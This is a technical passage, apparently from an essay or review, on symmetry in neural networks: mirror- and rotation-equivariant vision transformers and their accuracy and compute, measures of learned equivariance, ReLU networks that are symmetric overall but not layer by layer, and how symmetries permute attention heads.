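With $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, the input $(l, r) = (2, 0)$ gives $(6, 2)$. In the new coordinates, two multiplications give the same result, taking the sum from 2 to 8 and the difference from 2 to 4.

The sum and the difference correspond to the two irreducible representations of the mirror group, as the average and the deviations of a list do for permutations. The zeros again follow from Schur's lemma. A larger layer has many features of each kind. If half are invariant and half change sign, the weight matrix splits into two blocks, each half as wide and half as high as the original, with zeros elsewhere. This halves the number of weights and multiplications.

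The nonlinear function has to be applied in the original coordinates, because the ReLU of $-d$ is not minus the ReLU of $d$, so the sign change would not carry through the layer. Bökman and colleagues therefore convert $s$ and $d$ back to a pair of values that mirroring swaps, apply the function to each, and convert the results forward again. This adds little computation and makes the neurons on which the function acts come in exact mirrored pairs, like an idealised version of the snout detectors in InceptionV1. Attention needs no such adjustment, because the score between a query and a key is a sum of products in which two sign changes cancel.

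Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, extended the method to all eight symmetries of a square (four rotations by quarter turns, each with or without a reflection). A feature with eight copies would ordinarily need an 8×8 matrix with 64 weights. Under the symmetry constraint, each weight depends only on which of the eight symmetries relates the two copies it connects, so only eight weights are free. The curve circuit follows the same rule, but here it holds exactly.

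In the new coordinates, the eight values split into four single numbers and two pairs. The moves either leave each single number unchanged or multiply it by −1, and they rotate or reflect each pair like a point in a plane. Here too, an equivariant layer can't mix the different types. It multiplies each single number by its own weight and mixes the two pairs with a 2×2 matrix, so it has $4 + 4 = 8$ weights. It applies the matrix twice, once for each coordinate of the pairs, so it needs $4 + 8 = 12$ multiplications. An ordinary layer has 8 times as many weights and needs about 5.3 times as many multiplications.

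### Accuracy and computation

Both groups trained vision transformers on ImageNet using an established recipe, DeiT III. Their best models were hybrids, with symmetric layers in the first half only. Nordström and colleagues built two kinds of hybrid. One discards all orientation information at the halfway point, so its answer is exactly invariant. The other continues with unconstrained layers that can use the orientation. The table gives accuracy at two model sizes, and its other columns describe the larger one.

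| Symmetry | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy, larger model | Accuracy, smaller model | Change on rotated images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 632 | 168 | 84.6% | 84.2% | −12.6 |
| Mirror, all layers | 316 | 87 | 84.4% | 83.4% | not reported |
| Mirror, first half | 474 | 127 | 85.0% | 84.5% | −13.4 |
| Eight moves, first half, then invariant | 362 | 104 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 0.0 |
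| Eight moves, first half, then unconstrained | 356 | 102 | 85.0% | 84.5% | −13.4 |

Nordström and colleagues' hybrids match the ordinary model with about 40% less computation. The small gains in accuracy are less certain, because the figures for the ordinary models come from earlier publications and Bökman and colleagues trained each of their models only once. They also didn't tune the training settings, which puts the symmetric models at a disadvantage. Nordström and colleagues trained their own baselines for a second method, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. A classifier trained on the resulting features reached 81.7% with the ordinary model, 81.9% with the invariant hybrid and 82.2% with the other hybrid. The invariant hybrid did slightly worse than the ordinary model at labelling every part of a scene, scoring 33.9 against 34.7.

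Symmetry reduced accuracy more in small networks. Making all the layers of a transformer with 87 million parameters mirror-equivariant lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 82.2%, and the smallest transformer failed to train under the same constraint. The accuracy of ResMLP-S24, a small network without attention, fell from 79.4% to 74.9%. Bökman and colleagues suspect that the training recipe restrains models with so few parameters too heavily.

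The speed gain is also smaller than the saving in operations. The larger hybrid with all eight moves processed 660 images per second, only 16% more than the ordinary model's 569, because at these sizes the hardware spends much of its time moving data. In a speed test with every layer symmetric, the gain grew with model size and reached 3.5 times at the dimensions of a 22-billion-parameter model, though nobody has trained a fully symmetric model of that size.

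Part of the efficiency comes from the blocks themselves. To separate their effect from that of the symmetry, Nordström and colleagues kept the blocks but replaced the symmetric first layer with an arbitrary one, so the network no longer had to be equivariant. This lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 82.4% at the size of the 87-million-parameter transformer. The symmetry helps, but a network with the same pattern of zeros and no guaranteed symmetry is nearly as accurate.

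In the table, the invariant hybrid and the ordinary model differ by 0.1 points on upright photographs and by more than 12 on rotated ones, which neither had seen in training. Which behaviour is better depends on the task. Nordström and colleagues attribute the advantage of the unconstrained second half to ImageNet photographs being upright, which makes orientation a useful clue. White blood cells have no natural orientation, and the invariant hybrid did better on them than the ordinary model by most measures. Neither group compared the models' outputs image by image on upright photographs, so it is unknown how closely the models agree even on those.

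### Whether the symmetric transformers are easier to read

Neither paper tests interpretability. Nordström and colleagues show the filters that the first layer applies to each patch, sorted by how they transform, and note that some look round and that the two training methods produce different textures. They do not trace a circuit or ask whether anyone can predict the model's behaviour from its weights.

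The architecture removes one obstacle that Olah and colleagues met, because the designer of a symmetric layer knows in advance which neurons are copies of which, without gaps or exceptions. An analyst who understood one neuron would understand all eight copies. But the reduction in analysis is small relative to the size of these models. One square weight matrix in the larger transformer has about 1.6 million entries, and the symmetry still leaves about 205,000 free numbers. In the hybrids, the unconstrained half contains about 315 million of the 356 million parameters. Leaving part of the network free, as Ông and Bökman also do in their vision transformer, helps accuracy but keeps most of the weights in their ordinary, unreadable form.

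Symmetry also doesn't separate different meanings within one neuron. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Eight exact copies of such a neuron would be just as hard to understand as one. The curve detectors are easy to understand because each has one main meaning, and understanding one then helps explain its rotated copies.

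In a fair comparison, analysts would explain the same behaviour in an ordinary and a symmetric transformer of equal accuracy, then measure how well their explanations predict each model's responses to new images. Until someone does this, the evidence shows only that symmetric models need less compute, not that they are simpler to understand by the order of magnitude Olah and colleagues hoped for.

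### How much symmetry ordinary vision models learn

Bökman and colleagues argue that building in mirror symmetry hardly restricts a network, because ordinary networks learn it from the data. Suppose that mirroring an image changes a layer's activations by a fixed matrix $A$. Mirroring twice restores the image, so $A^2 = I$. In suitable coordinates, $A$ is therefore diagonal with entries $+1$ and $-1$, which correspond to the invariant and sign-changing features of the symmetric model. The constraint then only makes explicit a structure that the network would have learned anyway.

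The argument depends on how closely any matrix fits this description. It also doesn't establish the proportions of the two kinds of feature. Bökman and colleagues assume equal numbers, but cite earlier work in which classifiers often learned more invariant features than features of the other kind. The argument is more convincing for mirroring than for rotation. The ordinary transformer lost 12.6 points on rotated photographs, which shows that training on upright images did not make its answers invariant to rotation.

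*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers. The Lie derivative measures how fast a model's equivariance begins to fail as an image is shifted, rotated or sheared, and it is zero for a perfectly equivariant model. It can't measure mirroring, because an image can't be mirrored by a small amount. Model size, the amount of data and the training method affected equivariance much more than architectural features designed to improve it. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on unfamiliar kinds of images, where built-in symmetry would be most useful. Equivariance dropped by similar amounts in convolutional networks and transformers.

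Those results do not show whether the hidden layers are equivariant in a form that an analyst could use. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) proposes an automatic measure to replace the kind of manual inspection that Olah and colleagues did. For hidden layers, it uses correlation instead of the more common cosine similarity, which can be misleading. For example, the lists $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though one rises where the other falls and their correlation is −1.

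A harder problem is knowing what the symmetry should do to the hidden activations. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compared ordinary convolutional networks, trained on transformed images, with networks built to be equivariant under rotations by multiples of 45°. The two kinds performed similarly, but the layers of the ordinary networks failed a test of equivariance. That test assumed that rotating the image only rotates each neuron's response map. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 would fail it, because rotating the image also moves the response from one neuron to another. For the networks built to be equivariant, the test took into account how the neurons change places, which was known from the design. The result therefore rules out one simple form of layerwise equivariance in the ordinary networks, but is compatible with their having families of rotated neurons.

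*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) measures equivariance without specifying how the hidden activations transform. It uses the mutual information between a layer's activations for an image and for its transformed copy, which is how much one reveals about the other. The highest possible value implies that some reversible map connects the two. This makes the test widely applicable but also easy to satisfy. Any layer that preserves all the information in its input reaches the highest value for every reversible transformation, even with random weights, because its activations determine the image and therefore the transformed image too. Equivariance makes a network easier to understand only when the map is simple enough to write down, like the reordering of ten curve detectors.

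## Small ReLU networks that are symmetric overall but not layer by layer

In InceptionV1, rotating the image moves activity from one curve detector to the next, but a network with a symmetric output doesn't have to contain copies like these. An analyst who knows the symmetry of a task therefore can't be sure what to look for in the hidden layers. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that the layers must be symmetric if the weights are identifiable, but ReLU networks don't always meet this condition. A network with only three neurons can have a symmetric output and a hidden layer that no group action makes equivariant. Computing the same function with symmetric layers takes six neurons.

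### Why identifiable weights lead to symmetric layers

Let $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$ be a network with one hidden layer, and suppose that multiplying the input by an invertible matrix $A$ leaves the output unchanged. Because $W_1(Ax) = (W_1A)x$, transforming the input has the same effect as replacing $W_1$ with $W_1A$. The weights $(W_1, W_2)$ and $(W_1A, W_2)$ therefore compute the same function.

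If the weights are identifiable, a known parameter symmetry must turn one pair into the other. Such a symmetry is an invertible matrix $k$ that acts on the hidden neurons and commutes with the nonlinear function, so that $\sigma(kz) = k\,\sigma(z)$. For tanh, $k$ can reorder the neurons and flip their signs. For ReLU, it can reorder them and multiply them by positive numbers. So some $k$ satisfies

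$$W_1 A = k W_1 \quad \text{and} \quad W_2 = W_2 k^{-1}.$$

The first equation makes the hidden layer equivariant, since $\sigma(W_1Ax) = \sigma(kW_1x) = k\,\sigma(W_1x)$. The second means the output layer gives the same result whether or not $k$ has acted on the neurons.

The matrices for different transformations must also combine as a group action requires. If $k_A$ is the matrix for $A$ and $k_B$ is the matrix for $B$, then $W_1AB = k_AW_1B = k_Ak_BW_1$, so $k_Ak_B$ works for $AB$. The theorem's definition of identifiability allows only one such matrix for each transformation, so $k_Ak_B$ is the matrix for $AB$.

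Shahverdi and colleagues extend this argument to any number of layers and find a group action for each hidden layer in turn. If the output should change along with the input, the last layer's weights absorb the change in the output, just as $W_1$ absorbs the change in the input.

Unused neurons need separate treatment. Take a network with hidden neurons $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\sigma(2x_1 + 3x_2)$ and output weights −2 and 0. Its output stays the same when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are swapped, but the value of the second neuron can change. Because that neuron's output weight is 0, its incoming weights can be set to zero without affecting the network's output, and the theorem then applies.

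Mathematicians have proved the required identifiability for tanh, a family of sigmoid-like functions and sufficiently high powers. Shahverdi and colleagues conjecture that it holds much more widely if one can first replace the weights with others that compute the same function. Their proof also assumes that the first layer can absorb any transformation of the input into its weights. The layers of *Deep Sets* can't do this because their weights are already tied. The theory does not cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so it does not apply to the in-context classifier.

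### The theorem does not determine the hidden symmetry

The theorem guarantees that some group action exists on each hidden layer, but many actions are possible. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image. When the image is flipped, its hidden neurons could swap values in mirrored pairs, or each neuron could be mirror-symmetric by itself and keep its value. With tanh, a neuron could also change sign. A designer who imposed mirrored pairs would get a symmetric network, but not necessarily the one that training would have produced.

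In some cases the hidden action nearly determines the weights. Shahverdi and colleagues generalise an earlier argument by Marchetti and colleagues (2024), whose *Harmonics of Learning* concerns the first layer of invariant networks in which each neuron has its own scaling symmetry. A ring of $n$ inputs shows why Fourier features, which are waves of different frequencies, appear in such networks. Suppose that shifting the inputs by one place only multiplies a neuron by a number $\lambda$, which may be complex. Each of its weights is then $\lambda$ times the one before, so going round the ring they are proportional to

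$$1,\ \lambda,\ \lambda^2,\ \dots,\ \lambda^{n-1}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda^n = 1.$$

This is a discrete wave with a whole number of periods around the ring. An analyst who knows the symmetry and the type of hidden action needs to learn only the neuron's frequency and overall scale. If the hidden action instead permutes neurons, one neuron's weights are free and the symmetry determines only those of its copies.

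### Mirrored images in small networks

To see whether trained networks have this structure, Shahverdi and colleagues trained four-layer autoencoders and classifiers on CIFAR-10 images resized to 14 × 14 pixels. The symmetry was left-right mirroring. Mirroring an image should mirror the output of an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and leave a classifier's label unchanged. The training data included mirrored images, and in the second half of training a penalty discouraged the network as a whole from breaking the symmetry. Nothing constrained the hidden layers directly. The first nonlinear function was either tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and none of the networks used ReLU itself.

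The researchers drew the incoming weights of each of the 64 first-layer neurons as an image. With tanh, some images were mirror-symmetric and others formed mirrored pairs, sometimes with the signs reversed in one of the two. Mirroring the input therefore reorders the neurons and flips some of their signs, and these two operations are exactly the parameter symmetries of tanh. With GELU, many neurons were instead paired with neurons that had the negated weights, particularly in the autoencoder.

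The following identity, which holds for both ReLU and GELU, explains the negative pairs:

$$\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t.$$

Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights can together pass on a number unchanged, which helps an autoencoder because it has to reproduce its input. The numbers passed on this way can transform linearly with the image even when the neurons do not change places.

The researchers also measured how well a fixed matrix could turn each layer's activations for an input into its activations for the mirrored input. They fitted the matrix to 100,000 noise images and tested it on another 100,000. An error of 0 would mean perfect equivariance. Flipping the images upside down, which the penalty did not encourage, served as a comparison:

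| Measured after | Transformation | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nonlinear function | Left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| First nonlinear function | Up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Second linear layer | Left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Second linear layer | Up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

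The GELU autoencoder's error falls from 0.40 to 0.11 after the second linear layer. The identity explains this drop, because that layer subtracts one neuron of a pair from the other. An analyst who looked only at the first hidden layer would have found little symmetry, even though the network is much more symmetric after the next linear layer.

The fitted matrix did not have to be a reordering of neurons, so its low error is weaker evidence than the matching weight images. The researchers chose a strong penalty on large weights to make those images more distinctive, and they describe the networks' performance as modest. They present the experiment as an illustration of the theory, and it serves that purpose well. In another autoencoder, whose first layer had eight attention heads, mirroring the image roughly mirrored most attention patterns and swapped the patterns of two heads.

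### Three neurons that do not change places

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, give a ReLU network in which the hidden symmetry is missing altogether:

$$F(x, y) = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-y) + \sigma(y - x).$$

Changing the signs of both inputs leaves the output the same, but the neurons that produce it are different:

| Input | $\sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(-y)$ | $\sigma(y-x)$ | $F$ |
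|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One neuron is active for the first input and the other two are active for the second. Reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive numbers can't change how many are active.

The outputs agree because of the identity above. It gives

$$F(x,y) - F(-x,-y) = x + (-y) + (y - x) = 0.$$

More generally, let $\alpha_i$ be the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $\beta_i$ its output weight, and suppose the network adds no biases before applying $\sigma$. The same calculation shows that the network gives equal outputs for every input and its negative exactly when $\sum_i \beta_i\alpha_i = 0$. In the example, the three weight vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ add up to zero. The condition constrains only the sum, so the neurons need not match each other.

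No group action on the three hidden values, linear or not, makes the first layer equivariant. The inputs $(-1, 1)$ and $(-2, 0)$ both give the hidden values $(0, 0, 2)$, but their negatives, $(1, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$, give $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 0)$. The transformation for negation would therefore have to send $(0, 0, 2)$ to two different outputs, which no function can do.

The weights are not identifiable either. Negating each weight vector gives $\sigma(-x) + \sigma(y) + \sigma(x-y)$, which computes the same function but is not a reordered or rescaled version of the original. The step of the proof that requires a matrix $k$ therefore fails. A redundant neuron is not the cause, because the function has creases (lines where its slope changes) at $x = 0$, $y = 0$ and $x = y$, and each crease needs its own neuron.

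Three neurons can produce these creases in only these two ways, apart from reordering and rescaling, and the reversed network has the same problem as the original. The function therefore has no layerwise equivariant version with three neurons. Shahverdi and colleagues write in their introduction that equivariant layers are "the only possible way" to build an equivariant network. This claim is too strong for ReLU. They later discuss the identity as an obstacle and suggest that the theory may need larger symmetry groups and a broader notion of submodels, but larger groups alone could not account for this example.

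Networks that are symmetric overall but not layer by layer are also common among small symmetric ReLU networks. A network with three hidden neurons and two inputs has six free parameters after accounting for rescaling. Requiring equal outputs for opposite inputs leaves four. If the hidden layer must be symmetric too, each active neuron needs an opposite partner, so only one pair can be active, and that pair has two free parameters. Almost every three-neuron ReLU network with this symmetry therefore lacks a symmetric hidden layer. This count doesn't show which of these networks training would find.

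### How often ReLU weights are identifiable

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open region of identifiable weights, so weights in that region remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change. The number of independent directions in which changing the weights changes the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function.

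This theorem covers the three-neuron network's architecture, but the network's weights lie outside any identifiable region. Exactly symmetric networks occupy a thin slice of all possible weights, as the condition $\sum_i\beta_i\alpha_i = 0$ illustrates, so a result about some open region can't establish whether they are identifiable.

Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open region of weights that are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed. The weights in this region can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without changing the function, so pruning unused neurons from a deep ReLU network is not enough to justify applying the theorem on symmetric layers.

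For networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have completely classified the ways different weights can give the same function. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), reordering and rescaling neurons are the only ways for typical weights, and in the exceptional cases several neurons add up to a linear function. The weight reversal above is one of these exceptions, because the two versions differ by a sum of linear terms that cancel. There is still no general description for networks with more than one hidden layer.

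### The same function with six neurons

A symmetric hidden layer for $F$ needs six neurons. In a layerwise equivariant ReLU network, the hidden action can only reorder neurons and multiply them by positive numbers. Changing the sign of the input changes the sign of every incoming weight vector, so for each neuron with weights $\alpha$ there must be another whose weights are a positive multiple of $-\alpha$. $F$ has three creases, and each requires at least one neuron and its opposite partner, which makes six.

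Chen and colleagues show that six are enough:

$$F(x,y) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) + \sigma(y) + \sigma(-y) + \sigma(y-x) + \sigma(x-y)\big].$$

Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = |t|$, this equals $\tfrac12(|x| + |y| + |x-y|)$. At $(2, 1)$ it gives $\tfrac12(2+1+1) = 2$, as before. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the network has that symmetry too.

I find the six-neuron version easier to read, although it is larger, because the absolute values make it obvious that signs don't matter. In the three-neuron version, the reader has to notice that the weights cancel. But if a trained network used the three-neuron version, an analyst who searched for pairs of neurons, as Olah and colleagues did in InceptionV1, would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the symmetry.

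### Neurons that match up to a sign

Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022), in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, found a way to restore the hidden symmetry without doubling the neurons. They rewrite a ReLU network with one hidden layer as

$$f(x) = a^\top\sigma(Wx + b) + c^\top x + d,$$

where $b$ and $d$ are biases and $c^\top x$ is a separate linear term. Any neurons that together compute a linear function go into this term. Each remaining neuron has its own crease and a weight vector of length 1, and a fixed convention chooses between that vector and its negative. With these rules, every function has exactly one set of weights.

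The identifiability argument now works again. If a network is invariant under a finite group of rotations, reflections or permutations of its input, each group element must permute the network's neurons, up to sign. Because $\sigma(-t) = \sigma(t) - t$, a neuron whose sign is flipped differs from the original by a linear function, which the linear terms absorb. If we count the linear path as part of the hidden layer, the group acts on that layer and the layer is equivariant.

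Agrawal and Ostrowski show, for example, that networks invariant to rotations of the plane by multiples of 60° consist of two basic designs, which can be added together. One has six neurons whose weight vectors point in directions 60° apart. Rotating the input by 60° moves each neuron to the next, as a designer would expect. These neurons have a nonzero bias, and in the paper's plotted example, the function is flat near the centre and has twelve-sided contour lines.

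The other design has only three neurons and a linear term. Combining the linear term with one neuron leaves three weight vectors pointing 120° apart. A rotation by 120° permutes them, but a rotation by 60° turns each vector into the negative of another. The output stays the same under both rotations because the three vectors add up to zero, as in the network of Chen and colleagues. A linear change of coordinates turns one network into the other. The contour lines are hexagons, and the function rises from a sharp minimum at the centre.

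Agrawal and Ostrowski report that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly identified these signed designs before. The designs are not rare, though. For the eight symmetries of a square, acting on its four corners, the researchers counted five basic designs without sign changes and seven with them.

### Choosing the wrong hidden symmetry

The choice between designs can determine whether a symmetric network can solve a task at all. Agrawal and Ostrowski imagine that Alice generates data with one design and Bob tries to fit the data with another of the same size. Both designs are invariant when six inputs move around a ring, and both have three neurons. With a convenient choice of weights and no biases, the two functions are

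$$\text{Alice: } \tfrac12\big(|x_1 - x_4| + |x_2 - x_5| + |x_3 - x_6|\big),$$
$$\text{Bob: } \sigma(x_1 + x_4) + \sigma(x_2 + x_5) + \sigma(x_3 + x_6).$$

Moving every input one place around the ring permutes Bob's neurons. It also permutes Alice's terms, except that $x_3 - x_6$ becomes $x_4 - x_1$, which is the negative of her term $x_1 - x_4$ and so has the same absolute value.

Each neuron in Bob's design gives $x_1$ and $x_4$ the same weight, and likewise for the other two pairs, so his network can use only the sums of opposite inputs, while Alice's uses only their differences. For the input $(1, 0, 0, -1, 0, 0)$, Alice's function is 1. Every sum in Bob's network is zero, so his network gives the same output as it would for an input of all zeros, where Alice's function is 0. Training cannot fix this, because the two outputs are equal for any weights and bias that Bob's design allows.

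Agrawal and Ostrowski prove more generally that if the neurons of two basic designs move in the same way but differ in their sign changes, their weight vectors are perpendicular. They propose switching between such designs during a search for the best architecture, but had not tested this. A larger design with six neurons can approximate both functions, so Bob could also solve his problem by using a wider network.

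The number of neurons also affects which symmetric functions an ordinary network can represent. The basic designs for 60° rotations have three or six neurons, and a linear term takes two more. A network with $3k+1$ neurons, such as four or seven, can therefore be exactly invariant only if some neurons are redundant. Agrawal and Ostrowski conjecture that these sizes make the symmetry harder to find in training.

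### What symmetry costs at a fixed size

Chen and colleagues compare three sets of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and the same number of neurons. General networks have no constraint, end-to-end equivariant networks must have a symmetric output, and layerwise equivariant networks must also have symmetric layers. Each set contains the next, so adding a constraint can never lower the smallest achievable error. They show that each constraint can raise it, even if the target function has the symmetry.

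The paper uses a single neuron to show that requiring a general network to be equivariant end to end can increase its error. The only single neuron that gives the same output for every input and its negative always outputs zero, because an active neuron switches off when its input changes sign. An unconstrained neuron has a lower error because it can fit part of the target.

A simpler example, not taken from their paper, puts numbers on this gap. Let the target be $|x|$, let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and measure the mean squared error. A single neuron $c\,\sigma(x)$ is correct for positive $x$ when $c = 1$ and outputs zero for negative $x$. Its error is

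$$E\big[(|x| - c\,\sigma(x))^2\big] = 1 - c + \tfrac12c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 1$, where it equals 0.5. If the network must be even, meaning that $x$ and $-x$ give the same output, the neuron has to output zero and the error is $E[x^2] = 1$. Requiring the correct symmetry therefore doubles the error. With two neurons, $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ is even and has no error at all.

This gap depends on leaving out biases. A neuron with a bias could ignore $x$ and output a constant, which is an even function. The best constant, about 0.80, has an error of 0.36, lower than that of any neuron that responds to $x$. The constrained and unconstrained optima would then be the same, so the size of the gap depends as much on the architecture as on the symmetry.

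With three neurons, general networks and end-to-end equivariant networks can both represent the function $F$ exactly, but layerwise equivariant networks can't. Chen and colleagues prove that such gaps exist for particular target functions and network sizes, but they don't measure how large the gaps usually are or whether training would reach the best network of each kind.

### Repairing the loss with more neurons

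Group averaging turns a general network with $m$ neurons into a layerwise equivariant one with at most $m|G|$ neurons. Chen and colleagues cite Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) for the guarantee that averaging does not raise the expected squared error on a symmetric task. In the $|x|$ example, averaging $\sigma(x)$ gives $\tfrac12|x|$, which lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling the output weights then removes the remaining error.

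This guarantee requires symmetric data. If all the data had positive $x$, then $\sigma(x)$ would already be perfect, and averaging would increase the error. Doubling the output weights after averaging would repair this.

If the original network already has a symmetric output, doubling the neurons is enough, however large the group is. For symmetry under a change of sign, the proof takes one line. The average of the outputs for $x$ and $-x$ equals the original output, so

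$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(f(x) + f(-x)\big) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^m \beta_i\big[\sigma(\alpha_i\cdot x) + \sigma(-\alpha_i\cdot x)\big],$$

and this network has $2m$ neurons in opposite pairs.

For a larger group, averaging at first produces many more neurons. Chen and colleagues point out that the creases of an invariant function are already symmetric, so the transformed neurons add no new ones. Neurons whose weights point in the same direction can merge, which leaves at most two per crease, one facing each way. A leftover linear function may need another two. Since the original network needed at least one neuron per crease, careful treatment of the linear part keeps the total to at most $2m$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Agrawal and Ostrowski's earlier classification also implies this bound.

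For $F$, the group has four transformations: swapping the inputs, changing both their signs, doing both, and doing neither. Averaging the three neurons over this group gives twelve neurons, which merge into six.

Although the network is wider, it has fewer free numbers. In the six-neuron design, one group of four neurons shares an output weight and two input weights, and one pair shares an output weight and an input weight:

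$$b_1\big[\sigma(c_1x + c_2y) + \sigma(c_2x + c_1y) + \sigma(-c_1x - c_2y) + \sigma(-c_2x - c_1y)\big]$$
$$+\; b_2\big[\sigma(c_3x - c_3y) + \sigma(-c_3x + c_3y)\big].$$

The symmetric design has five parameters, compared with nine for three unconstrained neurons. Both counts include redundant scaling, and without it they fall to three and six.

Chen and colleagues argue that symmetric networks should perform well on new data partly because they can represent fewer functions. This is plausible when the task has the symmetry, since the constraint then removes only functions that cannot be correct. They support the argument by counting parameters and do not report training experiments. The comparison with nine parameters is also generous to the symmetric design, because the unconstrained set includes many functions that are not symmetric.

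### Unlimited width

These results are consistent with universal approximation theorems for equivariant networks, such as the guarantee for *Deep Sets*, because those theorems allow the network to grow without limit, whereas Chen and colleagues fix its size. For example, a network with symmetric layers can't represent $F$ with three neurons but can with six.

Group averaging gives a short proof of universality for finite groups. Let $s$ be an invariant target, and let $f$ be an ordinary network whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ for every input in a bounded region that the group maps to itself. Then the averaged network $\bar f$ satisfies

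$$|\bar f(x) - s(x)| \le \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}|f(g\cdot x) - s(g\cdot x)| \le \varepsilon,$$

because $s(g\cdot x) = s(x)$. The averaged network is therefore at least as accurate in this sense and symmetric as well. Chen and colleagues credit Ravanbakhsh (2020) with using group averaging to prove universality. The cost is again up to $|G|$ times as many neurons.

Shahverdi and colleagues note that universality and their theorem do not imply each other, since universality is about whether some sufficiently large network with symmetric layers can approximate a function, while their theorem is about the exact function of a given network and whether that network's layers are symmetric. Agrawal and Ostrowski add that two universal architectures can still differ in which functions they represent at each finite size, so universality does not justify treating all symmetric designs as interchangeable.

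Symmetric layers also don't guarantee readable weights. Chen and colleagues show that the group average of any deep network is layerwise equivariant when built as a single network, with $|G|$ copies of the original side by side. Transforming the input permutes the copies, so every layer is equivariant, but each copy still contains all the original weights.

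## Attention heads that a symmetry permutes

A ReLU network can have a symmetric output even if no group action permutes its neurons. In an attention layer, however, any symmetry must permute the heads, or clusters of heads, and transform their QK and OV matrices accordingly, as Ông and Bökman (2026) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*. An analyst who knows the symmetry can therefore look for this structure in the weights. Designing a fixed symmetric architecture is harder, because heads can be permuted in many ways and the designer must choose one.

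### What the theorem requires

Let $M_h$ be the QK matrix of head $h$ and $R_h$ its OV matrix. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the layer's output at token $i$ is

$$T(x)_i = \sum_h \sum_j a^{(h)}_{ij} R_h x_j, \qquad a^{(h)}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top M_h x_j)}{\sum_m \exp(x_i^\top M_h x_m)}.$$

The group acts on every token in the same way, through a matrix $\rho(g)$ that preserves lengths, such as a permutation or rotation of the coordinates. Suppose first that all heads have different QK matrices and that no OV matrix is zero. If inputs and outputs transform in the same way, the layer is equivariant exactly when, for every head $h$ and every group element $g$, there is a head $h'$ with

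$$M_{h'} = \rho(g)\, M_h\, \rho(g)^{-1} \quad\text{and}\quad R_{h'} = \rho(g)\, R_h\, \rho(g)^{-1}.$$

The head $h'$ may be $h$ itself, in which case both of its matrices commute with $\rho(g)$.

Heads with the same QK matrix attend to the same tokens, and the layer adds up what they copy, so only the sum of their OV matrices affects the output. Ông and Bökman call such a set of heads a cluster. In general the symmetry group permutes clusters, and the individual OV matrices in a cluster don't have to be symmetric as long as their sum transforms correctly. A cluster whose OV matrices sum to zero has no effect, so its QK matrix can be anything. Even three heads and the six rotations of a hexagon allow 33 arrangements. Continuous rotations allow fewer. A layer has finitely many heads, so a tiny rotation can't carry one head to another, and each cluster must be symmetric by itself.

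The proof uses identifiability, as Shahverdi and colleagues do for ordinary layers. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) had already shown that, under conditions that include distinct QK matrices, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in changes of basis inside each head. Ông and Bökman also cover heads that share a QK matrix. They set all tokens but one to the same vector and expand the output in powers of the attention scores. Each power gives an equation, and together these equations separate the contributions of the different QK matrices.

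The theorem needs at least three tokens. With two, there is an exception that resembles the ReLU identity behind the three-neuron network. If one head has the QK matrix $M$, another has $-M$, and both have the same OV matrix, then the share of attention the first head gives to token A is the share the second gives to token B. Their combined output is therefore the OV matrix applied to the sum of the two token vectors, which doesn't depend on $M$, so the layer can be symmetric for any $M$. With three tokens, reversing the scores no longer swaps the shares, so $M$ doesn't cancel.

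If a layer has only one head, the symmetry has no other heads to swap it with, so both of the head's matrices must commute with the group unless the OV matrix is zero. The in-context classifier of Lutz and colleagues has one head per layer. If the theorem extends to the classifier's masked attention, layers with disordered matrices in the ordinary network can't be exactly equivariant in the original coordinates. Any symmetry in that network's output would then have to arise from several layers together or be only approximate.

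### Two heads and a mirror

Suppose each token consists of two numbers, the values of the left and right snout detectors, and mirroring swaps them. A layer with two different, active heads can respect this swap in two ways.

In the first case, each head is symmetric by itself, so all four matrices have the same form as the mirror-equivariant layers in vision transformers, with one value on the diagonal and another off it.

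In the second, the heads are mirror images of each other, for example with the QK matrices

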